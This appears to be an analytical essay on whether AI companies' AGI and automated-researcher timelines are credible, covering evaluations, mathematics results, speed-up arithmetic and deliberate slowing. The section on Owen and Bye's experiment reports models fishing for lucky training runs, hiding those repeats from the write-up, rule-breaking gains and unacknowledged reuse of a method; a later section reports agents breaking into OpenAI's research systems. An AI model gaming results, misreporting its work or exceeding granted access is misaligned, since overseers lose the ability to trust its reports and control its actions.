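Epoch is a small research organisation, and results differ in other workplaces. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite finding it poor at software engineering. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes freelance projects as well as a paid professional would. The best system managed 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8 per cent in July 2026, but still fell short on about five projects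 in six.

These results bear on Anthropic's date, the only one in the table that is due now. Its "powerful AI" was supposed to work through long tasks on its own, as a very capable employee would. In November, Epoch's graders did not find an AI that could do this, and Anthropic's deadline is only a few months away.

### Can a model invent a training method?

OpenAI's goal for 2028 is a system that does AI research, which is easier to test than intelligence in general. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment for Epoch that comes close to the right test. It went like this:

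1. The researchers picked a recent method that people had invented for the stage after pretraining. With this method, called SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.
2. They chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had finished training too early to know about it.
3. They gave each model 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, cut it off from the internet and asked it to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.
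4. They compared any improvement with the one SDPO had achieved.

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent once the researchers compared runs of equal duration and excluded improvements that came from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's method had almost no effect.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one run would eventually score well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. A laboratory using such a system would need people to check every result.

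Newer models did better, but they had probably read about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the original paper, it did not match the paper's score. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out.

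The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because SDPO is a success that people chose to publish, and most researchers with 3,000 hours of computing would not have invented something as good either. The comparison also covers only one task. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both answers.

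AI researchers had expected this order of events. Two years earlier, those Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Famous problems solved sooner than expected

Mathematical results from 2026 make it much harder to argue that AI lacks ideas. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

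Very few people had predicted anything like this. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought even a gold medal in a school mathematics competition was unlikely by 2025. Anthropic's phrase about matching Nobel Prize winners sounded extravagant in March 2025, but it now looks too modest for mathematics.

AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet fail to invent a moderately useful training method. One reason is that mathematicians had already stated the problem, and another is that a reader or a computer can check a proof line by line. Training experiments are expensive and partly random, so a researcher has to decide which ones are worth running and whether a small improvement is real. The models in Epoch's tests were bad at both.

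The difference may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from its work test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026. The models failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### Is the route known?

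When Kennedy announced the Moon landing, NASA's planners had already concluded that it needed no breakthrough. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes a similar claim about AGI in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He thinks the essential parts are the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), training on huge amounts of text, and teaching models to reason before they answer. All three existed by 2025. If he is right, the remaining work is engineering, which can be scheduled fairly accurately.

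The results in mathematics support him, since companies achieved them by developing those same methods. But nobody has a list of what AGI requires, whereas Low's group at NASA could list what a landing required and check each item against known physics. The most likely missing item is good judgement about open questions, because reinforcement learning depends on quick checks of the answer and open questions have none. More of the same training may produce judgement anyway, or companies may need a new idea.

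Fermi's team knew in 1941 that k was 0.87 and had to reach 1. OpenAI's researchers have no comparable measure of research judgement. They can see that agents succeed more often each month, but they don't know what level an automated researcher needs to reach, so they can't confidently predict a date from the trend.

### Dividing the work

The Human Genome Project could speed up by giving more work to more laboratories. AI companies can speed up part of their research the same way, since thousands of agents can write code and run experiments at once. OpenAI found that agents had also become good at fixing problems with its internal systems. Several teams held sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance has fallen, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

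The rest of the work limits how much this helps. If agents speed up only part of the research, the overall gain is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If agents do 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks agents do worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main obstacles. Planning and setting priorities are still a very small part of what agents do at OpenAI.

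Several companies are also working towards AGI, as several worked on COVID-19 vaccines. A forecast for the whole field is safer than a promise by one company, because only one of them needs to succeed. But the companies use very similar methods, and if those methods can't produce good research judgement, all the companies will probably be late.

### Changing the promise, and selling it

IBM kept the names of its quantum processors when it changed what they would do, and OpenAI could likewise keep the term "AI researcher" while changing what it means. In October 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025), published by TechCrunch, described the goal as a fully automated researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI described a system "that can work under human supervision". The company has a good safety reason for wanting supervision, but a supervised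 system is also easier to build than an unsupervised one, and it is easier to say that it has arrived.

Customers limit this freedom because they can try the models themselves. But they cannot try a system that OpenAI uses only internally, and an automated researcher may well be one.

AI companies also have a financial reason to name early dates. As TechCrunch noted, OpenAI announced its two goals on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the goals alongside plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. Investors are more likely to fund that spending if they expect the result in 2028 than in 2040. The US Air Force's 1958 Moon plan, with its early date and low price, had a similar purpose.

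Early dates can also hurt the builder, because they alarm the public and invite regulation, and a company that misses one loses credibility with the same investors. A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that Altman exaggerated, and he met the first of the two targets with three weeks to spare. The motive is a reason to check the specification carefully, since relaxing it is the easiest way for a company to make up for a date that was too early.

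### A technology that speeds up its own development

For decades, computers helped engineers design better chips without doing the engineers' thinking, but AI may eventually do most of the work of improving AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* (2026) that models are so good at programming that they already automate a major part of AI research, and that this speeds up everyone who works on it.

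A steady speed-up can shorten a forecast a great deal. Suppose an automated researcher requires six more years of work at today's pace, and the pace doubles every year. The wait t in years then satisfies

(2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2 = 6

which gives about 2.4 years. A builder who had ignored the speed-up and announced six years would have a slip ratio of 0.4. If the work turned out to be twice as large, the wait would be only 3.2 years, because most of the extra work would come when the pace was fastest.

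When a technology keeps accelerating, a mistake about how much work is left therefore has a small effect on the completion date, but a mistake about whether the acceleration will continue can have a large one. With no speed-up, the six-year project still takes six years and the larger one takes twelve.

The evidence so far shows some acceleration but not how long it can last. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep up with such figures. Anthropic's research has sped up too, though METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

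### Builders who may choose to go slower

NASA halted crewed flights after the fire in 1967, and Oxford paused its vaccine trials when a volunteer fell ill. Both stopped because something had gone wrong, and still wanted to finish as soon as they safely could. Some AI companies say they might stop because their technology works too well. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving AI quickly becomes too capable for people to control. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

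OpenAI has already slowed down briefly. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had broken into its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted Astra further, because early evidence suggested the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Within a week, computing power devoted to models of Astra's class had fallen by another 59 per cent.

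However, the restrictions on Astra reduced total computing for this kind of training by only about 2 per cent, based on OpenAI's percentages. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall in Astra's computing. A limit on one model may therefore delay that model without delaying the company much, and OpenAI announced its research intern a month later, on schedule.

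A wider agreement could have more effect. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The technology news site The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control. They suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, which rises and falls with a model's pretraining loss. Four days later, Kaplan, at Anthropic, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

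No company has signed such an agreement, so it doesn't yet change any date. Governments could also cause delays. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of general-purpose AI models, but such a restriction would do less to stop a company from using a model in its own research.

Deliberate slowing would also make the dates harder to score. If OpenAI has no automated researcher in March 2028 because it chose to wait for better safeguards, its forecast of what it could build may have been right. But a company that is late for other reasons could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference without access to its research.

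### How far to trust March 2028

The best argument for trusting OpenAI is that its staff have more information than anyone else. They use unreleased models and know how much computing power will arrive next year. Pfizer had a similar advantage in October 2020, when it knew its own enrolment figures and the experts who thought a vaccine that year was very unlikely did not. Outsiders have also repeatedly been too pessimistic about AI, especially in mathematics. And not all builders have kept moving their dates back. In 2023 Legg gave roughly the same date for human-level AI as he had in 2011, long before language models worked well, and that date no longer looks strange.

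However, AI has one of the longest records of insider optimism of any technology. Herbert Simon, who helped build some of the first AI programs, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. Even if that came true tomorrow, the slip ratio would be about 3. Legg's steady date is also a single case, and people remember it because it has held up well.

OpenAI's automated research intern is weaker evidence than it seems that the company will build an automated researcher on schedule. In October 2025, 11 months before the intern was due, OpenAI already had agents that did much of an intern's work. Similarly, Intel had a working test chip two years before each new process went into production. It met those dates, then missed the ones it had announced without a test chip. In tests published so far, agents are very good at engineering but still need someone to tell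 them which results matter, and none works like an early version of an automated researcher.

OpenAI will probably announce something called an automated AI researcher by about March 2028, unless it decides to slow down. It is much less certain that the system will choose its own research questions as well as a good scientist does. A fair way to find out would be Kirgis and colleagues' method, in which researchers with unpublished papers grade the system's answers to their own questions. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its progress, but its September announcement did not commit it to an outside test of that kind.
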